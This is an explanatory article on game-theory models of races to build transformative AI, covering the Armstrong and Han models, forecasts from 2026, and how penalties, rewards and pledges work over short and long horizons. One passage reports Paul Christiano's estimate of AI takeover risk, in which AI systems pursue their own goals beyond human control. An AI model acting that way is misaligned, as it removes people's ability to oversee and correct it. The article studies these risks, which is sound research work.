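# How expected time to transformative AI changes which race interventions help

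## Races, horizons and the interventions at issue

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Several companies are trying to build it, with varying help from their governments, and the first to succeed may gain profits or power that latecomers can never match. Writers on the subject call this competition an AI race. They worry that a developer that takes the time to test a system, guard it against theft and hold it back until it behaves as intended may lose to a rival that skips those steps. Researchers and governments have proposed many remedies, from fines to treaties. Some may work well when transformative AI is decades away and badly when it is close, or the reverse.

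Holden Karnofsky proposed the comparison with the industrial revolution in 2016, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. Forecasters more often try to predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Because AGI is a capability and transformation is an effect, the two could arrive years apart. Models of races mostly ignore such distinctions and have a single prize for finishing first.

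The horizon is the expected time, or number of development rounds, until someone wins the race. It differs from the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts. Someone can expect a horizon of twenty years and a takeoff period of six months. Hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 2 per cent a year adds up to a total risk of about 18 per cent over ten years, while a hazard of 10 per cent a year reaches 19 per cent in two.

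### Why speed and safety compete

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report published in *AI and Society* in 2016, uses game theory to show how sensible competitors can end up taking risks that none of them likes. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability equal to its team's s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everybody. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk because the losers never finish their AIs.

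A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also runs an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). This is the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If μ/(en) exceeds 1, the equilibrium is complete safety.

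With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, safety settles at one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the risk rises to 80 per cent. If there are two teams and each minds the other's success only half as much as a disaster, the risk falls to zero. A larger μ also helps, because skill then decides the race and teams gain little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the risk of disaster rises when every team's capability is public. The outcome then depends on the gap Δ between the leader and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must lower its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from overtaking. Its expected payoff from staying behind is (1 − e)s. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety falls to Δ/e, so the leader settles there, and a narrower lead means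 a less safe winner. In the two-team example, the average risk of disaster rises from one half to two thirds.

From this, Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams, building trust between them, steering research towards methods in which risk-taking gains little and, in certain conditions, keeping capabilities secret. None of this advice depends on when transformative AI arrives, because the model does not include time. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, describe the model as a "static n-player game". Each team chooses once, the scores are determined, and the race ends. Capability stands for how quickly a team could develop the technology, but only the differences between scores matter. The equilibrium is μ/(en) whether the finish is one year away or thirty. The teams earn no income during the race, and they get no later round in which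 to punish a cheat or learn from an accident. Armstrong and colleagues mention a dynamic version in a footnote, as a refinement they left out.

One could bring time into the model, for example by assuming that a near finish means a small μ, but that would be a guess about the world that nothing in the model supports. The same limitation applies to policies tested in this framework. Bova and colleagues added a pledge by which the winner gives away part of an enormous profit. The pledge works by reducing the effective enmity, and firms that gain from joining do so however remote they think the prize is. That may well be right, but the model could not have produced a different result. Testing whether the horizon matters requires a model with multiple rounds, such as the one discussed next, which separates short races from long ones.

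### Three distances that can come apart

"Near" can mean that transformative AI is actually near, that the racers believe it is, or that the regulator does. Suppose it is eight years away, but two companies both think it is two years away and the regulator thinks it is twenty. The companies skip their precautions because two years seems too short to take them. The regulator sees no hurry and plans to introduce rules in ten years, two years after the race has ended. If the hazard is 5 per cent a year, the companies think they are accepting a total risk of about 10 per cent, but the risk over the full eight years is about 34 per cent.

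Companies' behaviour in a race depends on how long they believe they have until transformative AI, so a convincing forecast could change their behaviour without changing when it arrives. The damage depends on how long they actually have. A regulator might choose an intervention for a twenty-year race when the true figure is eight years and the companies are behaving as if they had two. Even if the regulator corrected its estimate to eight, it still wouldn't know how the companies would react.

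### The interventions

The measures under examination are these:

- Penalties: a regulator fines or restricts developers that it catches skipping precautions.
- Rewards: a government or funder pays developers that take them.
- Pledges: developers commit themselves in advance, for example to safety rules or to sharing very large profits.
- Pauses and pacing: developers stop for a while, or deliberately go more slowly than they could, so that safety work keeps up.
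- Treaties: rival states agree on limits and watch each other for breaches.
- Early regulation: a government sets binding rules before it knows much about what the technology will do.
- Chip export controls: a state denies its rivals the advanced chips that large AI systems need.

Several of these would take years to set up, and in 2026 forecasters did not agree on whether there were years to spare.

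### How far apart forecasters stood in 2026

Estimates of the time until transformative AI ranged from about a year to several decades. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues treat as the most recent of its kind, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the median date was 2060. In 2020, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was about 2070. By early 2026, it was about 2033. Some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years.

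The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts called LEAP, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its methods. Members spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's results from April and May 2026. Respondents forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put the chance of such agreement before 2100 at 80 per cent and, if it does happen, expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting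 tournaments, expected it in 2047.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is at the near end of the range, and its published views have moved a good deal within a year. In December 2025 its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. By April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo had brought his median for that milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The group's forecasts changed little in August. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar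 work would follow before 2028, so on their view the takeoff period could well last only months.

Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the group's model-based forecasts had put the chance of such a large effect by November at under 4 per cent. The new forecast depends heavily on one uncertain measurement, and the group published it in a hurry, warning that it might contain modelling errors. It also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, so it describes a race without the interventions listed above.

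The same week, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. By takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth as humans do today, and that a person would be as helpless to stop them as to stop the US military, according to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. In an interview with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at roughly one in three if development does not slow, and the risk of takeover in that year at closer to 10 per cent than to 1. The figures differ because a takeover requires both that such AI arrives and that people fail to control it. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but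 spoke as a private citizen, and his numbers are one well-placed person's judgement.

### Why they disagree

Forecasts differ partly because they answer different questions. In the 2023 survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines that outperform humans at every task, although the two questions sound similar. Metaculus needs checkable criteria, and these set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used and when it affects society, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

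Different definitions do not explain the whole gap, however. The expert panel and the AI Futures Project both asked about AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all mental work. The panel's version adds a price limit and a vote, which might account for a few years but hardly for twenty. The panel answered six months before METR's estimate came out, and some members may have changed their forecasts since.

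The remaining disagreement is about how AI progress works. Some researchers think larger versions of present systems will be enough for transformative AI, while others think these systems lack something essential, such as a model of the physical world, that no amount of computing power will supply. People also disagree about how much AI can speed up AI research and how fast an economy absorbs a new technology. Factory electrification in the United States took two to four decades to raise productivity across manufacturing, though software spreads faster than electrical wiring did.

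People who accept the same data still extrapolate it differently. One popular measure is the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured in the hours a human professional would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, pointed out that nobody knows what task length would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any would. They added that people disagree strongly about whether the trend is faster than exponential, and that this choice alone can produce vastly different dates.

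Researchers' expectations also seem to vary with where they work. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found researchers in universities more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The sample is small, as only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part in the interviews, held in August and September 2025. Company staff see unreleased systems, but they also have an interest in people expecting such growth, and either could explain the difference.

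Recent track records favour people who expected fast AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. In the expert panel's own survey, the median forecasts from experts and superforecasters were that, by the end of 2026, AI would complete tasks of about three and a half hours with 80 per cent reliability. METR had already measured a model at three hours and six minutes before the survey closed in May. These results are a reason to discount the slower forecasts somewhat, but 18 months of results on coding and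 benchmarks are weak evidence about when AI will transform a society.

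## A race model in which the time to the finish decides the policy

In *To regulate or not* (2019), which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in revised form in 2020, Han, Pereira and colleagues model a race that can be short or long. Developers advance towards the finish in rounds, earn money along the way and differ in how careful they are. The main conclusion is that regulators need to know whether a race is short or long, because a rule that helps in one can do harm in the other. In some long races, Han and colleagues would prefer developers to take more risks.

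### How the race works

Two developers race to complete W steps. A developer that takes precautions completes one step per round, at a cost of c per round. A developer that skips them avoids this cost and completes s steps per round, where s is greater than 1, so it needs only W/s rounds. The first to finish wins a prize B, and they split it if they finish together.

Both also sell products along the way. The market is worth b per round, and they share it in proportion to their speed. In any round there is a probability p_fo that outsiders find out about an unsafe developer's conduct. Nobody then buys its product in that round, and a rival that escapes detection takes the whole market. The average income per round is therefore:

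| Own choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | m_SS = b/2 − c | m_SU = (1 − p_fo) × b/(s + 1) + p_fo × b − c |
| Unsafe | m_US = (1 − p_fo) × sb/(s + 1) | m_UU = (1 − p_fo²) × b/2 |

Skipping precautions can also cause a disaster that wipes out everything the developer has earned, including the prize. The probability of disaster is proportional to the share of rounds in which the developer skips precautions, so it is p_r for a developer that always skips them and half that for one that skips them in half its rounds.

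Developers in Han and colleagues' model can be always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer plays safe in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. This strategy represents companies that would prefer to be careful but cut corners once they see a rival doing so. Similar strategies often sustain cooperation in other repeated games.

A strategy's payoff is its average per round over the whole race. For the two unconditional strategies it is:

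| Own strategy | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | B/(2W) + m_SS | m_SU |
| Always unsafe | (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + m_US) | (1 − p_r) × (sB/(2W) + m_UU) |

An unsafe developer finishes in W/s rounds, so a prize of B adds sB/W to its average payoff per round. A safe developer with an unsafe rival loses the race and receives only its income.

Conditionally safe developers behave like always-safe ones when they meet each other or an always-safe rival. They fall behind an always-unsafe rival in the first round and never catch up, so they get none of the prize. Their average payoff against this rival is (s/W) × m_SU + (1 − s/W) × m_UU, and the rival's is (1 − p_r) × [sB/W + (s/W) × m_US + (1 − s/W) × m_UU].

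### How strategies spread

Developers in the model belong to a population, usually of 100, whose members race in pairs and copy those who do well rather than working out their best move. A developer that earns f_A compares itself with one that earns f_B and adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))), where β sets how strongly earnings guide imitation. At β = 0.1, a developer has a 73 per cent chance of copying one that earns 10 more per round and a 50 per cent chance of copying one that earns the same.

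Developers try a strategy at random so rarely that the whole population usually plays the same one. When a developer does try a different strategy, it either disappears or takes over. Han and colleagues use the chance that each strategy will replace another to calculate how much of the time each one prevails.

A strategy is risk-dominant over another if it earns more against a rival who is equally likely to play either one. In a large population, the risk-dominant strategy displaces the other more easily than the other displaces it, so we can say that safety spreads when it is risk-dominant over unsafety. Whether safety is better for the developers as a group depends instead on whether they earn more when all are safe or when all are unsafe.

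### Short races

A race is short when B/W, the prize divided by the number of rounds, is far larger than b, the market's value per round. In the standard example, the prize is 10,000, the race takes 100 rounds and the market is worth 4 per round. The prize is therefore worth 100 per round, so income and safety costs hardly matter.

If everyone is safe, each developer averages B/(2W). If everyone is unsafe, each averages (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W). Safety is collectively better when 1 > s(1 − p_r), which means:

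p_r > 1 − 1/s

To find out when safety spreads, add up what each strategy earns against the two kinds of rival. A safe developer gets B/(2W) against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets (1 − p_r) × sB/W against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one. Safety therefore spreads when B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W), or:

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

For s = 1.5, the thresholds for p_r are 0.33 and 0.78. In the dilemma zone between them, developers would earn more if all were careful, but carelessness spreads anyway. At p_r = 0.6, developers would average about 51 per round if all were careful, but they end up with about 31 when all are careless.

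Enforcing safety raises developers' average earnings only inside this zone, where p_r is between 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, the risk alone makes developers careful. Below 0.33, enforcement lowers their earnings. At p_r = 0.1, for example, developers earn about 69 per round if they are all careless and about 51 if they are all careful. Han and colleagues acknowledge that some encouragement might still be useful outside the zone if developers are slow to copy what works.

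Members of the team simplified this advice for general readers in The Conversation. *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough* distinguishes "AI sprints" from "AI marathons" and recommends regulating the sprints first. The article omits the condition on risk, although by the paper's reasoning a sprint with low risk (p_r) needs no regulation.

The lower threshold also depends on averaging payoffs per round, which makes two unsafe developers that split the prize after 67 rounds do better than two safe ones that split the same prize after 100. Averaging makes sense if developers go straight on to another race, or if getting the technology sooner is valuable in itself. For a prize that someone wins only once, total winnings seem a better measure. Mutual safety is then worth B/2 and mutual unsafety (1 − p_r) × B/2, so safety is collectively better at any risk above zero,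 but it spreads only when p_r exceeds two thirds, whatever the value of s. Measured by total winnings, short races have no region in which regulation would do harm.

More competitors widen the dilemma zone. With N teams, safety is still collectively better above 1 − 1/s, but it spreads only above 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s), where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For s = 1.5, the second threshold rises from 0.78 with two teams to 0.88 with three and 0.94 with five. This is because a larger group is more likely to include at least one careless team, which is enough to beat all the careful ones.

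More teams also meant more risk in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, described by UChicago Harris, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter. Risk also depends on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found that unsafe development is less common when a few developers have many rivals and most have only a few.

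### Long races

In a long race, b is far larger than B/W, so the prize hardly matters. Safety is collectively better when p_r > 1 − m_SS/m_UU, and the speed advantage s has no effect on this threshold.

With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, p_fo = 0.5 and p_r = 0.2, two safe developers each earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 per round. Two unsafe developers each earn 1.5 before allowing for disasters and 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 afterwards, so both are better off if both are unsafe. But if one of them switches to being safe, its payoff rises to 1.8, because half the time buyers desert its rival and it has the market to itself. The rival's payoff drops to 0.96, so it would do better to become safe too. Each developer does better by being safe whatever the other does, so both choose safety and earn 1, although they would each earn 1.2 if both were unsafe.

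This is the reverse of the short-race dilemma, because developers are now more careful than is best for them as a group. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should promote risk-taking here, for example by monitoring less. With no detection, each developer would do better to play unsafe, and both would earn 1.6. When p_r is high, they found that moderate monitoring gives the highest average payoff.

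As more teams join, each still pays the full cost c of being careful but gets a smaller share of the same market, so careful teams earn less. With b = 4 and c = 1, four careful teams would each earn nothing. The larger region in which unsafety is collectively better therefore comes partly from assuming that the market never grows.

The reversal also requires fairly good monitoring. With the same b, c and s, and with only always-safe and always-unsafe developers, it occurs when p_fo is above about 0.18. Below that, a long race has an ordinary dilemma over a narrow range of p_r. With no detection, safety is collectively better when p_r is above 0.5 but spreads only when p_r is above 0.64.

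Han and colleagues nevertheless report a reversed dilemma at low levels of detection. This result comes entirely from the conditionally safe strategy, whose payoff looks wrong. Against an always-unsafe rival, a conditionally safe developer acts unsafely in every round after the first, so it should run almost the full risk p_r. Yet its payoff lacks the factor (1 − p_r) that reduces the earnings of always-unsafe developers.

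The preprint leaves this factor out, and so does its follow-up, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020). The omission could be deliberate. In the follow-up, the chance of a disaster depends on how often the winner skipped precautions, and a conditionally safe developer finishes just behind the winner. In the preprint, however, the risk depends on each developer's own conduct.

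The factor matters a good deal in a long race but makes no difference in a short one, where the prize outweighs all income. In the published model of a long race, conditional safety starts to spread at half the level of risk at which safety becomes collectively better, so there is a wide range of risk levels where caution spreads even though it is collectively worse. Including the factor makes the two levels coincide, which eliminates that range. Han and colleagues reach the same result in an appendix for disasters that hit both racers equally.

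The worked example still holds after the correction. Conditional safety would spread only when p_r is above 0.33, rather than 0.17, so at p_r = 0.2 it would lose to unsafety, but unconditional safety would still win.

### How the horizon changes the game

Han and colleagues treat short and long races as separate cases and argue that regulators need only know which kind they face. Their payoff formulas can also show what happens in races of intermediate length. The calculation below, which they did not publish, uses those formulas with B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, p_r = 0.6 and p_fo = 0.1. It includes only always-safe and always-unsafe developers, and finds which strategy gives a developer the higher payoff against each type of opponent, without modelling imitation.

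Against a safe rival, a safe developer averages 5,000/W + 1 per round and an unsafe one 6,000/W + 0.864. Safety pays more once 1,000/W falls below 0.136, at about 7,350 rounds. Against an unsafe rival, a safe developer averages 0.84 and an unsafe one 3,000/W + 0.792, so safety pays more only above 62,500 rounds. Mutual safety beats mutual unsafety at every length. Three examples show the pattern:

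| Rounds to the finish | Both safe | Safe, rival unsafe | Unsafe, rival safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.0 | 0.84 | 60.9 | 30.8 |
| 20,000 | 1.25 | 0.84 | 1.16 | 0.94 |
| 100,000 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

Below about 7,350 rounds, unsafe play is always the better reply, whatever the other developer does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both developers end up worse off than if both had played safe. Pledges without enforcement won't hold, since a developer gains by breaking its word even when it trusts its rival to keep its own.

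Exposure alone does not help much either. Even if detection were certain, an unsafe developer in a 100-round race would lose all its income and still average 60 against a safe rival, compared with 51 for staying safe. Han and colleagues found that exposure changes nothing in a short race, even if it ruins a developer's sales for many later rounds. A measure has to affect the prize or the speed advantage, for instance by barring an unsafe winner from using its system or by slowing unsafe developers down. A fine could also work, but to make safety the better reply to an unsafe rival in a 100-round race, it would have to exceed about 30 per round, more than seven times the income of the whole market.

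From about 7,350 to 62,500 rounds, each side prefers to match the other, staying safe if its rival is safe and cutting corners if its rival does. Each therefore needs confidence that the other will be safe, which could come from pledges backed by inspections or from a rule that binds everyone from the same day. Such measures could be temporary, because once both sides are safe, neither gains by going back to cutting corners. They are needed most below about 21,700 rounds, where imitation favours cutting corners, whereas beyond that it favours safety. Fines can be small in this range. At 20,000 rounds, a fine of just over 0.1 per round would make safety the better choice even against an unsafe rival.

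In races longer than 62,500 rounds, safe play is always better and new rules would add nothing. But existing monitoring would have to stay, because without detection, unsafe play is the better reply to an unsafe rival however long the race lasts.

Conditionally safe developers make the change happen earlier, but how much earlier depends on the missing factor. Imitation favours them over unsafe developers from about 2,900 rounds under the published payoffs, but only from about 19,200 rounds when the factor is included.

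All these boundaries double if the prize, B, doubles, so a developer that expects twice the prize behaves as if the finish were half as far away. In the example, the prize equals the whole market's income over 2,500 rounds. Safety becomes the better reply to a safe rival when the race lasts about three times that long, and to an unsafe rival when it lasts 25 times that long.

Suppose winning the race to transformative AI is worth ten years of the whole market's present income. The boundaries are then at about 29 and 250 years, and most forecasts made in 2026 are below both. For a twenty-year race not to be a prisoner's dilemma, the prize would have to be worth less than about seven years of income. Anyone who expects AI to transform the economy presumably thinks the prize is worth much more. With these values, the type of measure would be the same whether the finish is two years away or twenty.

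Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, gave artificial general intelligence as an example of a technology that would probably take a very long time to develop. That alone does not make the race long in the model's sense, because the prize would also be very large.

The risk of disaster matters at least as much as the horizon. If p_r is 0.5 and everything else stays the same, unsafe play is the better reply in a race of any length. If it is 0.7, safe play is always the better reply to a safe rival, and also to an unsafe one in races longer than about 9,150 rounds. All three ranges exist only when p_r is between about 0.58 and 0.67. Nobody can estimate the risk of an unbuilt technology that precisely. Han concedes that a regulator who knows the time-scale must still estimate the risk and the gain from taking it, and that the data are usually missing early in development.

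### What the conclusions depend on

In the basic model, a disaster harms only the developer responsible. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a safe rival loses part of its earnings. The short-race thresholds stayed the same, because a safe developer that is losing to an unsafe one has little left to lose. In long races, unsafe behaviour became more common and the reversed dilemma shrank. Even in this version, only the developers suffer losses, and welfare means their average earnings.

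Harm to outsiders would change the advice considerably. Suppose each disaster does them harm equal to k times one developer's share of the prize. In a short race, safety is then better for society when p_r is above (1 − 1/s)/(1 + k). With s = 1.5, raising k from 0 to 10 lowers this threshold from 0.33 to 0.03. Developers don't bear the extra loss, so safety still spreads only when p_r is above 0.78. Almost all of the region where Han and colleagues warn against regulation becomes part of the dilemma zone.

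Their case for promoting risk in long races is weaker still. In the worked example, developers earn 0.2 more per round when all are unsafe than when all are safe, with a one-in-five chance of disaster. That advantage disappears if the harm to outsiders from a disaster equals what a safe developer would have earned in the same time. The argument might suit a race to build better advertising software, but it is hard to apply to systems that could harm large numbers of people.

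In the model, W is also fixed in advance and every developer knows it. Han and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure of unsafe conduct, or a loss of public trust in AI, might delay the finish. A more serious restriction is that unconditional developers choose once for the whole race, so they cannot change their choice when a long race has only a few rounds left.

If one of two safe developers in a 100-round race skips its precautions in rounds 98 and 99, it moves at 1.5 steps per round in those rounds, finishes one round early and takes the whole prize. This nearly doubles its winnings. Its chance of disaster is 2/99 of 0.6, or about 1.2 per cent, because risk is proportional to the share of unsafe rounds. Even a conditionally safe rival would react too late. A developer could do the same at the end of a race of 100,000 rounds, so safe play is the better choice in very long races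 only if nobody can change policy near the end.

In the follow-up, Han and colleagues made the finish uncertain. The race has a fixed chance of continuing after each round, and W is its average length. Developers can't time a final sprint, but their expected wait never gets shorter. After 500 rounds, they expect to wait as long as they did at the start, which is not how people think about transformative AI.

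The 2020 model also includes only a few strategies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar race and found that players responded to their rival's last move and to their own position in the race. To explain the results, the researchers added a strategy with no counterpart in the 2020 model. It starts unsafe and then copies the rival, and in their model it did best at intermediate risk when imitation was strong.

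Imitation is also not an obvious guide to this particular race. Developers can learn from success only if they can observe the results of many races, and the race to transformative AI may happen once. The better-reply calculation avoids this problem, but it assumes that developers know the payoffs.

Finally, the model uses a single W for both the true distance to the finish and everyone's beliefs about it. The abstract of *To Regulate or Not* cites the Thomas theorem, a principle from sociology that even false beliefs have real consequences, and suggests that believing in a race could cause one. The payoffs cannot represent such a belief, or developers who expect different values of W.

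Suppose the finish is 70,000 rounds away but both developers think it is 5,000. A regulator that knows the true distance and relies on the better-reply calculation would expect them to play safe and would not intervene. But both would play unsafe, because that is the better reply when the finish is 5,000 rounds away. If the regulator could convince them that 70,000 rounds remained, they would have reason to play safe without any fine or treaty, at least until the finish was near.

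## Penalties, rewards and pledges, and how players behave in race experiments

In their follow-up paper on incentives, Han and colleagues studied measures that change developers' speed, since speed matters far more than income in a short race. In their model, a safe developer can slow an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. It can also speed up another safe developer by sharing staff or knowledge. Both actions slow the developer that takes them.

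### Penalties and rewards in a short race

The paper uses the standard short race of 100 steps, where the dilemma zone without incentives covers disaster risks (p_r) from 0.33 to 0.78.

Suppose that punishing costs as much speed as it takes away. If each side loses 1 step per round, the unsafe developer slows from 1.5 steps to 0.5 and the punisher stops moving altogether. The unsafe developer still wins, but the race lasts about 198 rounds instead of 67, so the prize is worth much less per round. Punishers then displace unsafe developers when:

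p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r)

Here r is the number of rounds the race takes, and the threshold is 0.60. If each side loses 1.5 steps or more, nobody finishes, and the threshold drops to 0.33, which eliminates the dilemma zone.

Except in that extreme case, the penalty works only because Han and colleagues average payoffs per round, so a later win is worth less. A developer that cares about its total winnings loses nothing by winning later.

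Penalties do more when they slow the punisher less. If a penalty slows the punisher by 0.3 steps per round and the unsafe developer by 1, they move at 0.7 and 0.5 steps per round, and the safe developer wins the prize. Safe behaviour then spreads even when there is no risk. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation when the risk, p_r, is below 0.33. At p_r = 0.1, developers would lose about a quarter of their earnings. As before, this does not count harm to outsiders.

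The model also assumes that the penalty starts one round after the first offence, but real investigations take longer. At the speeds just given, an unsafe developer that goes unpunished for the first 37 rounds builds a lead that the safe one can't close in time. If a regulator needed two years to detect an offence and act on it, this penalty would fail in any race that a safe developer would finish in less than about five and a half years.

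Rewards have a stricter condition. If a developer gives up k steps of its own speed to add g steps to another's, helpers displace unsafe developers when p_r > 1 − (1 + g − k)/(3s). The help must therefore add more speed than the helper gives up. With g = 3 and k = 1.5, the threshold for p_r is 0.44. But safe developers that accept help without giving any outcompete helpers, so helpers die out and unsafe developers can then return.

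In the simulations, penalties reduced unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone at least as well as rewards did, except when rewards were both expensive and very effective. Rewards never caused over-regulation. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are safer while the risk is unknown, and that penalties are more effective once the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

### Pledges that bind only those who sign

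In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model a race in which two developers first decide whether to promise to be safe. The promise takes effect only if both sign. If a signer breaks it, the rival or an outside body such as the European Union slows that signer down. Developers that refuse to sign can take risks without punishment. The strategy that makes the scheme work is to be safe with fellow signers, punish those that cheat, and skip precautions against anyone that refused to sign.

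Signers protect themselves from exploitation by skipping precautions when they race refusers. When a signer races an open refuser, both are unsafe and earn the same. Their earnings differ only when they race their own kind, so signing spreads exactly when two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones, meaning p_r is above 0.33. There would be no dilemma zone if everyone were honest.

Few developers that signed a pledge and then cheated survived in the simulations when punishing set the punisher back 0.3 steps and its target back 1. With those values, developers that openly refused to sign dominated at low risk, signers that punished dominated at moderate risk, and developers that were safe without signing dominated at high risk. Some cheaters persisted when punishing set the punisher back a full step. At p_r = 0.6, pledges still led to less unsafe behaviour than penalties alone under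 most combinations of losses to the punisher and its target.

The model covers only pairs, so it doesn't address what four willing signers should do about a fifth company that refuses. Letting developers refuse is also less attractive if disasters hurt outsiders. In the earlier example, where outsiders lose ten times a developer's share of the prize, safety is better for society when the risk is above 0.03, but developers would openly refuse to sign until the risk reached 0.33. A penalty on everyone would cover the risks between 0.03 and 0.33.

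### The same incentives in a long race

Han and colleagues tested all three incentives only in races of 100 rounds, but their payoff formulas also apply to long races. The table gives the risk above which developers using each incentive displace unsafe ones. The long-race figures are new calculations, with b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no chance that outsiders discover unsafe conduct. The short-race figures exclude income, and the long-race figures exclude the prize.

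| Incentive | Short race | Long race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Costly penalty (each side loses 1 step) | 0.60 | Never |
| Cheap penalty (punisher loses 0.3, unsafe rival loses 1) | Any risk | 0.67 |
| Reward (helper loses 1.5, safe rival gains 3) | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Pledge, against open refusers | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Safety is better for developers as a group | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The penalty that also stops the punisher backfires in a long race because the punisher then has nothing to sell and leaves the whole market to its rival. The penalty that sets the punisher back less does slightly worse than no penalty because it makes the unsafe developer lose the race, and in this version of the model only winners risk a disaster. If every unsafe developer ran that risk, the threshold would be 0.36, low enough to cause some over-regulation. Rewards have no effect because two safe developers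 of equal speed split the same market however fast they go.

Pledges are the most robust of these interventions. Signing spreads against open refusal exactly when safety is better for the group, whatever the length of the race, so a regulator could offer a pledge without knowing the horizon. But enforcing the pledge still depends on the horizon. In a long race, a cheater slowed to 0.5 steps earns 1.67 per round, while a player that keeps its word earns 1.

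Fines would work better in a long race. A fine of 1.4 per round cancels a developer's whole gain from being unsafe against a safe rival, whereas the 100-round example in the previous section needed a fine of about 30. A pledge could suit either kind of race if the penalty for breaking it reduces speed or the prize in a short race and takes money in a long one.

### Unequal competitors

These models let any developer race any other. Cimpeanu and colleagues instead placed up to about a thousand developers in networks, where each competes with its neighbours and copies them. They ran races of 100 and of a million rounds. The network made almost no difference when every developer had the same number of rivals, but it mattered when a few developers, called hubs, had far more rivals than the rest.

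In short races, hubs tended to act safely and led others to do the same, so safety spread at lower levels of risk. In long races, hubs tended to act unsafely whether or not this was good for the group. Unsafe behaviour sometimes persisted at risks where everyone would have earned more by being safe.

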